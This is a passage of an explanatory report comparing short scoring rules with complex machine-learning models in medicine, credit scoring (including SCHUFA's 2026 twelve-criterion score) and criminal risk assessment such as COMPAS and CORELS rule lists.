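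They then removed everything except age, sex and the previous year's healthcare costs. The regression scored 0.821, the boosted trees 0.841 and the deep network 0.839. Dropping the other 22 variables lowered each model's score by only 0.003, and the boosted trees with three variables scored higher than the regression with all 25.

The complex models therefore gained little from combining many facts. Their advantage probably came from capturing the shape of the relationship between past and future costs. A plain regression gives every extra yen the same weight, although a rise from 0 to 100,000 yen may imply a very different change in future costs than a rise from 2,000,000 to 2,100,000. An additive model could fit a curve to past costs and remain readable, but Osawa and colleagues did not test one.

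A gap of 0.02 in AUROC can still matter. Out of 1,000 people, about 50 will be in the expensive group. At the thresholds that Osawa and colleagues report, the boosted trees correctly flag 34 of them and wrongly flag 114 other people. A regression with a penalty on large weights, which has the same AUROC as plain regression, also correctly flags about 34 but wrongly flags 142. An insurer that offers a nurse's visit to everyone flagged would therefore offer 28 fewer visits per 1,000 people if it used the boosted trees.

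The gap also depended on how common the outcome was. For the top 1% of spenders, the penalised regression scored highest, at 0.86 against 0.85 for boosted trees. For the top 10%, boosted trees led by 0.88 to 0.85. The complex model did better when it had ten times as many cases to learn from, as expected from the argument about sample size.

### A seizure score that fits on a card

The 2HELPS2B score, unlike most of the regressions so far, is short enough to work out by hand at the bedside. Critically ill patients can have seizures without visible convulsions, and doctors need an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to detect them. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures*, a 2022 review, reports that continuous monitoring finds such seizures in about 16% of critically ill adults suspected of having them. But continuous monitoring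 is laborious and costly, according to *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (2025). A score based on the first stretch of the recording can help doctors decide how long to keep monitoring.

The name of the score lists its six items.

| Part of the name | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz (twice a second) | 1 |
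| E | Isolated spikes or sharp waves typical of epilepsy | 1 |
| L | Repeating discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain, or separate repeating discharges on both sides | 1 |
| P | "Plus" features: extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| S | A history of seizures | 1 |
| 2B | Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges that may be very short seizures | 2 |

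The card gives a seizure risk of 5% for 0 points, 12% for 1, 27% for 2, 50% for 3, 73% for 4 and 88% for 5. These figures follow the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points)).

A patient with a past seizure and repeating discharges on one side gets 2 points, which means a risk of 27%. Fast activity on top of the discharges adds a third point and raises the risk to 50%.

The neurologist Aaron Struck and colleagues published the score in 2017, in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*. They developed it from several thousand recordings, using an algorithm that searches for the best whole-number points. The AUROC was about 0.82, and the predicted risks were on average within about three percentage points of the observed frequencies. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs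 in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied the score to 670 routine recordings from a Taiwanese intensive care unit. The most common item in those recordings was a history of seizures.

That is also the only item that does not require a trained reader. For the other five, an expert has to recognise a pattern in the waves, so much of the difficult work is done before anyone adds up the points. This kind of validation shows whether the card gives the right risks, but not whether a larger model would do better on the same patients.

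### Early-warning scores in hospital wards

Early-warning scores are bedside rules that can be tested directly against complex models. Nurses use them to notice when a patient on an ordinary ward is getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians introduced the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, in 2012. It combines breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, heart rate, temperature and level of consciousness into a total between 0 and 20 (*Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, 2026). Each measurement gets 0 to 3 points depending on how abnormal it is, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. NHS England requires its hospitals and ambulance services to use the 2017 version, NEWS2.

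*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven sites of a Connecticut hospital group. The outcome was death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours.

| Score | Type | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | Proprietary, boosted trees | 0.895 |
| NEWS2 | Public point score | 0.831 |
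| NEWS | Public point score | 0.829 |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary | 0.828 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary | 0.808 |
| MEWS (an older score) | Public point score | 0.757 |

NEWS did as well as the Rothman Index and better than the Epic index, which Edelson and colleagues call the most widely available score of its type. When they set NEWS and the Epic index to catch about the same share of deteriorations, NEWS set off alerts for 115,301 stays and the Epic index for 121,471, and NEWS caught 370 more deteriorations. However, the two commercial indices are proprietary, so these results may be better evidence about secret formulas than about complex ones.

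eCART beat NEWS clearly, by 0.066, and was ahead at all seven sites. With the thresholds matched in the same way, the two caught nearly the same number of the 16,693 deteriorations (13,989 for eCART and 14,055 for NEWS), but eCART needed alerts on only 73,761 stays, 36% fewer than NEWS. NEWS did give earlier warning at this setting, with a median of 31 hours before the event instead of 22. Some of the researchers work at AgileMD, the company that sells eCART.

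A point score fitted to the same patient records as eCART, with age and a few laboratory results added, might close part of the gap between NEWS2 and eCART. According to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026), NEWS2 came from expert opinion and ignores age, frailty and laboratory results. eCART was fitted to those records and uses more information.

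*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of about two million hospital stays in Denmark, in which researchers examined which patients benefit from a more complex model. They compared NEWS with boosted trees that also used laboratory results and medical history to predict death within 24 hours. Overall, the boosted trees correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS did. The gain was 0.9 per 10,000 among patients with a NEWS of 4 or less, and 78.1 per 10,000 among those with a NEWS of 7 or more.

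The overall gain is small partly because very few ward patients die within any given 24 hours, so even a perfect model could add few correct identifications per 10,000. For patients who looked well, blood pressure and temperature hardly mattered either. Removing them from NEWS reduced correct identifications by only 0.1 per 10,000, compared with 60.2 for patients who already looked very ill. A hospital could use a very short rule for most patients and keep the complex model for the few with high scores, though nobody has yet shown in a trial that this saves lives.

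### How long an operation will take

*Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model* (Rosenthal, Perron and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the clearest cases of a complex model outperforming a simple one on structured data. Hospitals need to predict how long each operation will last so they can plan the use of their operating rooms. The record system at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania mostly does this by averaging the times of similar past operations. Rosenthal and colleagues trained boosted trees on 46,767 operations, using facts about the patient, surgeon, procedure and hospital, and tested them on 8,728 later operations.

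The average error fell from 52 minutes to 40. The model explained 78% of the variation in operation length, compared with 50% for the record system. The biggest gains were in avoiding large overruns, with the share of operations that ran more than an hour over the prediction falling from 13.8% to 9.7%. The improvement in ordinary cases was modest, with only 213 more operations coming within 30 minutes of the prediction.

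About a fifth of the operations had no usable history, so the hospital used standard times for each procedure instead of an average of past times. In this group, the share running more than an hour over fell from 37% to 23%. The boosted trees could still use what they had learned about the surgeon and the patient from other operations.

However, the rule that Rosenthal and colleagues' model beat was very basic. They did not report how a regression with the same variables would have performed, and the most important variable in their model was the average time of similar past operations.

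### The count

The table sorts the comparisons in which both models predicted the same outcome for the same patients. The figures are AUROCs, except those for length of surgery, which are the share of variation explained.

| Prediction | Simpler model | Score | Best complex model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of diabetes | Regression, 7 variables | 0.95 | 0.94 | Match |
| Death after hip surgery, facts before surgery | Regression, 10 variables | 0.748 | 0.751 | Match |
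| Death after heart surgery | EuroSCORE II | about 0.82 | about 0.83 | Match |
| Death after hip surgery, facts before surgery | Regression, 16 variables | 0.756 | 0.772 | Close |
| Death after hip surgery, all facts | Regression, 11 variables | 0.817 | 0.838 | Close |
| High healthcare costs | Regression, 3 variables | 0.821 | 0.841 | Close |
| High healthcare costs | Regression, 25 variables | 0.824 | 0.844 | Close |
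| Four outcomes after surgery | Regression, 69 variables | 0.010 to 0.030 lower | 0.755 to 0.955 | Close |
| Death after hip surgery, all facts | Regression, 27 variables | 0.829 | 0.865 | Clear win for complex model |
| Deterioration on the ward | NEWS | 0.829 | 0.895 | Clear win for complex model |
| Length of surgery | Average of past cases | 0.50 | 0.78 | Clear win for complex model |

In total, there are three matches, five close results and three clear wins for the complex model. These proportions are not a reliable estimate for medicine in general, because the studies are not a random sample and four of the rows come from a single study.

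Only four rows involve a model short enough to apply by hand. The two regressions, with three and seven variables, matched the complex model or came close. NEWS and the average of past cases did clearly worse, but both used less information than the models they were compared with, and neither was fitted to the outcome in the way the regressions were.

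## Can a short scorecard judge credit risk as well as a complex model?

Banks have used point scores to judge loan applicants for decades. Lenders normally fit these scorecards to records of who repaid, whereas experts drew up the hospital warning score NEWS from clinical opinion. Credit scorecards are therefore a fairer test than NEWS of how well a short rule can predict.

### How a variable becomes points

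Most credit scorecards are logistic regressions on variables that the analyst has first cut into ranges. For each range, the analyst divides the share of all repaid loans that fall into it by the share of all defaults that do. The logarithm of that ratio is the range's *weight of evidence*.

Take an invented lender with 10,000 past loans, of which 9,500 were repaid and 500 defaulted.

| Time at current address | Repaid | Defaulted | Odds of repaying | Weight of evidence | Points |
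|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 1,900 (20%) | 200 (40%) | 9.5 to 1 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 1 to 9 years | 4,750 (50%) | 225 (45%) | 21 to 1 | 0.11 | 23 |
| 10 years or more | 2,850 (30%) | 75 (15%) | 38 to 1 | 0.69 | 40 |

The lender has to choose a scale. Here 20 points double the odds of repaying, so

points = weight × weight of evidence × 20 / ln 2,

and the analyst then shifts the results so that the worst range gets 0. People in the top range have four times the odds of people in the bottom range, which is two doublings, or 40 points.

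When the regression has only one variable, the weight in this formula is 1. The weight usually falls once the regression includes other variables that overlap with the first, such as the age of the oldest bank account. At a weight of 0.5, the three ranges would be worth 0, 12 and 20 points.

The ranges let a scorecard follow a curve, which the plain regression for Japanese healthcare costs could not do. But a scorecard only adds up points, so if a recent move matters only for people with large debts, the score won't reflect that unless the analyst thinks of it and adds a combined variable.

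### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, held the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, a public contest. It released anonymised records of about 10,000 people who had applied for a line of credit secured on their home, with 23 variables from their credit reports. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain their predictions. The organisers expected entrants to build opaque models and add explanations afterwards.

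Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues entered a transparent model instead, described in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018). They sorted the 23 variables into ten groups, such as late payments and recent credit inquiries. A small scorecard for each group gives a risk between 0 and 1, and a final regression weights and combines the ten risks. The model had an AUROC of about 0.80 and classified roughly 74% of applicants correctly, about the same as the neural networks and boosted trees they tried.

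The model matches the complex one, but it is not a simple rule, since nobody would work through its ten scorecards and final regression by hand. A team from IBM Research won first prize with a method that produces short if-then rules.

The dataset also suited readable models. One of the 23 variables was already a risk estimate, so much of the modelling was done before the contest began. Most of the others were counts and percentages of a kind that credit analysts had refined over many years. With only 10,000 cases, a neural network had little chance to find subtle patterns.

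### Larger comparisons

*Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets. Several beat logistic regression, and the best combined many different models, but the most elaborate methods often did no better than simpler combinations. Lessmann and colleagues concluded that beating logistic regression was no longer an achievement and that new methods should have to beat a random forest.

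*Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (Gunnarsson, vanden Broucke and colleagues, 2021) compared deep networks with other methods and found that XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, performed best. Networks with many layers took far more computing than networks with few but did no better.

Both studies relied heavily on rankings. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) gives a better idea of the size of the gap. It uses data on millions of American mortgages, far more than most benchmarks offer. Its random forest predicted default better than a logistic regression by roughly 0.01 AUROC, which is on the border of a match.

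The results on the two credit datasets in the 2025 and 2026 tests described earlier don't overturn this. Readable models did about as well as opaque ones on both, but the rules that matched a deep network on credit card defaults were far too long to apply by hand. The German dataset is also small and decades old, so it is weak evidence of how much a modern bank with millions of customers could gain from a complex model.

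### A better algorithm or better data?

Lenders who adopt machine learning often start using new data at the same time. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes both changes together, contrasting traditional scores based on a few variables, such as income, employment and repayment history, with newer models that can draw on large amounts of behavioural and transaction data. If such a model beats an old scorecard, the comparison does not show whether the method or the data was responsible. Separating the two requires fitting both a regression and a complex model to the old data, then fitting each again to the old and new data combined.

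Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of new data alone in *On the Rise of FinTechs* by using logistic regression for every model. They studied a German online shop that sends goods before the customer pays. For each order, the shop recorded a few facts that cost it nothing to collect, including device type, email provider and time of day.

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Credit bureau score | 0.683 |
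| Facts about the order | 0.696 |
| Both | 0.736 |

Adding the new facts to the bureau score raised the AUROC by 0.053 without changing the algorithm. This is about five times the random forest's gain on the mortgages, but the ratio is only a rough guide because the two settings are so different. An unpaid parcel and a mortgage default have different causes, and a bank already knows much more about a mortgage applicant than a shop knows about a visitor.

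Lenders can judge credit risk from cash-flow data, which are the deposits, withdrawals and balances in a person's bank account. *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019), by the American non-profit research organisation FinRegLab, analysed data from six lenders that already did this. Cash-flow measures alone generally predicted default about as well as traditional credit scores. They also often separated good from bad risks among people with the same traditional score, so they contained information that the credit reports lacked.

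Adding bank-account data should improve predictions most for people who have never borrowed. Their credit reports are nearly empty, so no algorithm can predict much from them, but many of these people have a bank account with years of transactions. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), FinRegLab examined machine learning and cash-flow data together and found that each can improve predictions.

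Lenders can use transaction data without an opaque model. A scorecard can assign points for whether a balance fell below zero in the past three months as easily as for time at an address. But someone first has to turn thousands of transactions into a few such variables, and complex models may have a real advantage in that step.

### Germany's twelve criteria

SCHUFA, a private German company, holds data on more than 68 million people. Banks, phone companies and online shops buy its scores before they sign contracts. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a new score, which it describes as the sum of points from twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999. Consumers can see the stored data in a free account and, according to SCHUFA, work out the score themselves "without any statistical expertise". The score is a simple rule by the definition used here, and probably one of the most consequential anywhere.

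These are the published points for six of the criteria.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None: 264. Settled at least two years ago: 152. Settled one year ago: 135. Just settled: 100. Still open: no score |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past 12 months | None: 117. One: 82. Two: 44. Three or more: 0 |
| Inquiries from outside banking in the past 12 months | None or one: 99. Four or more: 0 |
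| Time at current address | Under 7 months: 0. From 7 months: 6. From 10 years: 63. From 15 years: 75. From 20 years: 94 |
| Age of oldest credit card | No card: 24. Under 6 months: 0. From 6 months: 14. From 1 year: 23. From 5 years: 59. From 10 years: 74. From 15 years: 81 |
| Mortgage or other property loan | Yes: 55. No: 0 |

Payment defaults carry the most weight, and SCHUFA calculates no score at all while a default is open. It simply tells the company that asked. The age of the oldest bank contract adds up to 69 points, according to SCHUFA. Together these seven criteria account for 779 of the 999 points. The remaining 220 are spread over the other five, which include recent instalment loans and the remaining term of current loans. (Profee's *SCHUFA 2026 update* lists the maximum for all twelve.)

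Suppose a woman has lived at the same address for ten years and has made no applications in the past year. She then moves to another city and opens a current account there. Her points for the address fall from 63 to 0, and her points for account inquiries fall from 117 to 82, so she loses 98 points in total. That is almost as many as the 112 points she would have lost if she had stayed at her old address but had settled an unpaid debt two years ago.

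SCHUFA justifies the address criterion by saying that, in its statistics, people who moved recently have payment difficulties more often. Some other criteria are less intuitive. A person with no credit card gets 24 points because, SCHUFA explains, there is no credit risk. Anyone who then gets a first card receives 0 points on that criterion for six months. The application usually takes off another 35 points, although SCHUFA counts several inquiries within 28 days as one, so comparing offers in that period doesn't lower the score further. A property loan adds points because, SCHUFA says, people who have one default less often, partly because the bank has already checked them especially carefully.

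### What the new score replaced

The number of criteria behind the old score is disputed. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, puts it at around 100. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, puts it at about 250, as does Profee. A Handelsblatt article reposted by BIIA, a trade association, suggests an explanation: SCHUFA chose "twelve out of 250 possible criteria". On this reading, 250 is the size of the pool, and the old scores may have used about 100 of them. But none of these sources explains how it arrived at its number. (Huertas's list of the twelve new criteria also includes the consumer's age, which SCHUFA says it does not use, according to Biallo, a personal finance site.)

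There may be no single right number, because there was no single old score. SCHUFA had more than 50, according to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, an account of a briefing the company gave before the launch. Six were for whole industries, and others were for particular transactions or customers. Consumers saw a separate weighted average that played no real part in decisions.

The old scores also came from logistic regression, which SCHUFA told journalists at the briefing it would keep using instead of AI. The reform therefore replaced large proprietary regressions with a small public one. It can show what a lender loses by dropping variables, but not how a scorecard compares with boosted trees.

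SCHUFA also removed most interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Under the old system, applying for a credit card at a new bank could change the score through six factors, including the number of cards, the age of the oldest card and the number of bank contracts. SCHUFA planned to reduce this to two or three in the new score. It also wanted each factor to work in one direction only. In its data, the number of bank contracts hardly affected risk up to five, but the sixth increased it, which is accurate but hard to explain to a customer.

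### Did accuracy suffer?

No one appears to have published a comparison of the old and new scores on the same people. According to Huertas, SCHUFA says that the new score predicts well and that tests by its corporate customers confirmed this. But SCHUFA gives no AUROC for either score.

SCHUFA developed its old industry scores in 2016 from 2014 data. At the briefing before the launch of the new score, Andre Muhle, who led the work, said that newer data alone would have improved the predictions considerably. Removing factors that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, offset that gain, so SCHUFA expected the new score to be about as accurate as the old ones.

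If this is right, simplifying the score did reduce its accuracy. The new score may match the old one, but the old one was about a decade out of date. The proper comparison is with a large regression fitted to the same recent data, which by Muhle's account would have been more accurate than the twelve criteria. heise online reports no figure for the difference, so it could be a trivial 0.005 AUROC or a substantial 0.03. The new score was also not final at the time of the briefing.

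SCHUFA's other published result, according to Huertas, is that 83% of consumers stay in the same score class, while 9% move up and 8% move down. These figures measure how often the two scores agree, not how accurate they are, so they don't show which score was right for the 17% who changed class. That would be more than 11 million people if the share holds for everyone on file. Two people who stayed in the same class could also have swapped ranks within it.

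SCHUFA could answer this question by calculating both scores for a past date and counting who defaulted afterwards. It keeps historical payment data for testing the new score, Stegmüller reported in *SCHUFA* in July 2026.

### The complaints

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, published in June 2026 by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), collects complaints from its advice centres from March to May, the first months of the new score. People reported that their rating had dropped although their finances had not changed, and that SCHUFA answered their questions with general explanations. Others objected to losing points for moving house or switching to a cheaper bank. A 22-year-old complained that the score treated being young as a risk, since nobody that age can have a 15-year-old credit card.

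These are conspicuous cases that advisers described in detail, and vzbv warns that they can't be used to estimate how common such problems are. They are also weak evidence about the scores' accuracy. A person whose score fell may have been rated too high before. Time at an address can predict default without causing it, so SCHUFA's statistics may be correct even if the criterion seems unfair.

One complaint does show a limit of the score. A man with more than €300,000 in available savings and no debts got 695 points. He is presumably a very safe customer, but the score doesn't count savings. SCHUFA built it only from data it already held, so a neural network trained on the same records could not have taken his savings into account either. He needs a lender that looks at his bank account, which is again a reason to use cash-flow data.

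### The scores that consumers do not see

On 30 September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA sells other assessments besides the public score. Since the summer of 2025 it has offered lenders a separate mortgage score, which they request about 300 times a week, according to Hesse. This score uses different characteristics and weights, and more special models are to follow, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026). Some large customers can also get additional data from a pool of 40 characteristics, including the number of a person's existing loans and the size of their loan and leasing obligations.

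vzbv and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch criticised SCHUFA because consumers cannot check these assessments in the same way. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. The new score replaces the six industry scores by the end of 2028, and nothing more. The earlier briefing partly supports this. SCHUFA's slogan then was "One score for all", but it did make an exception for highly individual models.

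Since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what most influences its score (Schaaf, 2026, *Schufa*). In June, vzbv was still asking whether the new law would reliably cover every external credit score.

### Are twelve criteria enough for lenders?

The mortgage score is weaker evidence against the twelve criteria than it looks. IT Finanzmagazin points out that a bank would have a problem if it assessed a €500,000 mortgage the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan. Mortgages run for decades and are secured by a house, so predicting default on them is a different task that calls for different weights, but a mortgage scorecard could also have twelve criteria. The existing mortgage score gets 300 requests a week, or about 16,000 a year, which makes it a small product for a company with files on 68 million people.

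The pool of 40 characteristics is stronger evidence that the twelve criteria miss something useful. It contains the kind of debt details that a simplified score leaves out, and large customers would have little reason to obtain them if the twelve criteria were enough. But banks have always combined bureau scores with their own information, such as income. A bank may want the number of existing loans to work out whether an applicant can afford the next instalment, rather than to judge how reliably the applicant has paid in the past.

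The slow adoption of the new score is also ambiguous evidence about its quality. SCHUFA says about 25% of the companies that had used the industry scores have switched, including only eight of its 100 largest customers. It expects 50% of all customers and 25 of the top 100 to have switched by the end of 2026. Large lenders may doubt the new score, but banks also generally have to notify their supervisor and get approval before they change, which takes time even if the score is excellent.

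Lenders will soon be able to test this on their own loans. During the transition, a bank can run both scores, using one for decisions and the other for checks, as SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, suggested at the briefing. After a year or two, the bank will know which borrowers defaulted and can compare how well the old score, the new score, and the new score with the 40 characteristics added predicted those defaults. If the additions raise the AUROC by less than 0.01, twelve criteria are enough for that kind of loan. If they raise it by 0.03 or more, the public score leaves out information that matters to lenders, and consumers can check only part of the calculation that decides their loan.

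## Do two or three facts predict reoffending as well as a commercial risk tool?

The company that sells COMPAS, the best-known risk tool in American courts, keeps its formula secret. Researchers can still check COMPAS scores against later arrests because the news organisation ProPublica obtained both for Broward County, Florida, and published them in 2016. Much of the argument about simple rules in criminal justice relies on this one dataset.

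COMPAS dates from the 1990s. After an arrest, a defendant answers 137 questions, such as whether a parent ever went to prison. The core version gives two scores from 1 to 10, one for the risk of any new offence and one for the risk of a violent one, as *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* explains. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Judges and parole boards use such scores to decide sentence lengths and early release, according to *Algorithmic fairness*. By 2018, COMPAS had assessed more than a million people (Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*).

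### Two facts against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, first compared COMPAS with ordinary people. They wrote short descriptions of 1,000 Broward County defendants, giving each one's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. They asked 400 people online to predict whether defendants would commit another crime within two years. Each participant judged 50 defendants, so 20 people judged each defendant.

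The average participant was right 62% of the time. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the participants' pooled judgements were right for 67% of defendants and COMPAS for 65.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Dressel and Farid also fitted models to the full set of about 7,000 defendants and tested them on people they had held back.

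| Model | Facts used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2 (age and number of earlier convictions) | 66.8% |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 66.6% |
| Support vector machine | 7 | 65.2% |
| COMPAS | Not public | 65.4% |

The support vector machine is a better test of whether complexity improves prediction than the two-fact regression that became famous for matching COMPAS. It can draw curved boundaries between the outcomes, but it did no better than a weighted sum of the same seven facts.

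The percentages are less impressive than they look. About 45% of the people in ProPublica's data had a new charge within two years, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right 55% of the time. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that even the 45% is too high, because ProPublica kept people whose two years were not yet up only if they had a new charge. Correcting this lowers the rate to about 36%, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right 64% of the time. He found that the error hardly affects COMPAS's accuracy, so on the corrected data its yes-or-no predictions are barely better than predicting "no" for everyone. The scores still separate higher from lower risks, which a ranking measure such as the AUROC would show.

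### A rule list with a proof

A regression on two facts still needs a calculator. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for a rule that needs no arithmetic at all. Their algorithm, CORELS, found this list in the Broward County data:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three earlier offences, predict rearrest.
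3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three earlier offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

Lists like this one were right for 66.5% of new cases on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and earlier offences, they got an even shorter list, which predicts rearrest for anyone with more than three earlier offences and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was also comparable to COMPAS's.

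CORELS comes with a proof that no better list of its kind exists. It gives each list a score, where lower is better:

score = share of people misclassified + 0.005 × number of rules.

The second term penalizes longer lists. Angelino and colleagues fitted each list to about 6,200 people, so an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 31 predictions.

The rules come from a set of about 122 conditions, each based on one or two facts. The order of the rules matters, so there are 1.8 million possible lists with three rules and 211 million with four. Checking every list in full would take too long, but CORELS can discard most of them in large groups.

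Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33.5% of people, for a score of 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. Suppose also that the first two rules of an unfinished list already misclassify 34.5% of people. Later rules apply only to people the first two don't cover, so they can't correct those mistakes. Even if they classified everyone else perfectly, the list's score would be at least 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355. CORELS can therefore discard every list that starts with those two rules.

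Other shortcuts work similarly. A rule that covers fewer than 0.5% of people can't improve accuracy enough to offset the penalty for adding it, and when several orderings of the same rules cover the same people, CORELS needs to keep only the best one. Once it has examined or discarded every possible beginning of a list, the best list it has found must be the best possible. On the problems that Angelino and colleagues tested, CORELS usually found this list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes.

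The proof covers only lists built from that menu, with that penalty, on the people used for fitting. It does not guarantee accuracy on new defendants, and a point score or a list with different age ranges could be better. Angelino and colleagues also print a version in which the second rule covers ages 21 to 23.

The researchers also tested eight other methods, including random forests and AdaBoost, which both combine many small models, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. This is better evidence about complexity than the comparison with COMPAS, but the opaque models were at a disadvantage. They ran with default settings and received only 13 yes-or-no facts, such as "aged 21 or 22", instead of exact ages and counts. Data this coarse contains few extra patterns for a flexible model to use.

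The rule lists also made mistakes similar to those of COMPAS. ProPublica had reported that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The lists do not use race, but they also produced more false alarms for Black defendants. Angelino and colleagues attribute this to age and criminal history, since the Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had an average of 4.4 earlier crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

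### Is COMPAS a complex model?

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant (formerly Northpointe) said the risk score uses six inputs, not the 137 that people often cite when they describe these results as a victory for two facts. Most of the 137 answers concern a person's needs, such as treatment or housing, and play no part in the risk score.

In *Setting the Record Straight* (2020), Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza again defended COMPAS, arguing that critics had confused its broad assessment of risks and needs with the narrower scales that produce the risk scores. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) identifies both as representatives of Northpointe.

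Outsiders can't fully check whether COMPAS uses a short formula, because the formula is proprietary. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* describes an attempt to reconstruct it from public data. The reconstruction suggests that the score depends nonlinearly on age, contrary to the company's description, but a formula with one nonlinear term can still be short.

If the company is right about the six inputs, the famous comparison is between a very small model and a slightly larger one. It then says almost nothing about whether complex models predict better. It does show that a secret formula and a long interview gave no visible gain in accuracy over facts that a court already has on file. (A long interview also leaves more room for errors in filling it in.)

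The company also complained that Dressel and Farid had no independent sample to test their model on. Dressel and Farid did hold back some defendants for testing, but these came from the same county and years as the rest. Their regression was therefore fitted to local conditions, while COMPAS was developed elsewhere. This advantage could explain why the two-fact model came out ahead, since the gap was only about a percentage point.

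### People against algorithms under realistic conditions

Dressel and Farid's participants had unusually favourable conditions. They saw only a few facts, all of them relevant, and learned after each answer whether it was right. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and varied these conditions.

With the original data and feedback, they got nearly the same result. Participants were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and a logistic regression 68%. They then asked about arrests for violent crime, which only 11% of the defendants had. COMPAS and the regression were both right 89% of the time, participants with feedback 83%, and participants without feedback only 60%. Participants greatly overestimated the risk even though the instructions repeatedly told them how rare the outcome was. (Predicting "no"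 for everyone would also have been right 89% of the time.)

Lin and colleagues also used records from two other states, with ten more facts about each person, such as work, education and drug use. In one state, about 9% of people returned to prison. The half of the group that participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with 50% for a random half. The LSI-R, an established checklist, placed 74% of them in its riskiest half, and the regression placed 80%.

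Scientific American reported that Dressel and Farid contested the new findings. But *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) used answers from Dressel and Farid's own survey and found that statistical models also gave better probabilities than the crowd did.

None of this supports complex models over simple ones, because the algorithms that beat people were logistic regressions, the LSI-R checklist and COMPAS, which may well be a small model. The ten extra facts improved the regression's ranking of defendants but hardly changed its share of correct yes-or-no predictions. Very few people in these two datasets had a risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no prediction was nearly always "no", even with more information. Two facts may therefore seem sufficient in Broward County partly because the dataset contains little else, and partly because the usual measure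 is too coarse to show the benefit of more information.

### A bail rule with two facts

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) tested a simple rule against complex models in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*. In many American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant without conditions or to set bail. Many defendants can't pay and wait for their trial in jail. In the jurisdiction that Jung and colleagues studied, the only risk a judge may legally consider is that the defendant won't return to court, so the rule predicts missed court dates rather than new crimes.

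Their method has three steps, which they call select, regress and round. The analyst first selects a few variables, either with software that adds the most useful one at a time or with the help of experts. A logistic regression on only those variables then gives each a weight. Finally, the analyst rescales the weights and rounds them to whole numbers:

points = round(3 × weight / largest weight).

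The largest weight here ignores plus and minus signs. Weights of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, for example, become 3, 2 and 1 points.

Software selected five variables for the bail rule, including unstable housing and the type of defence lawyer. Penalising poor defendants for their housing would be hard to justify, so after talking to experts in the prosecutor's office, Jung and colleagues kept only age and missed court dates.

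| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31 to 50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or over | 0 | | |

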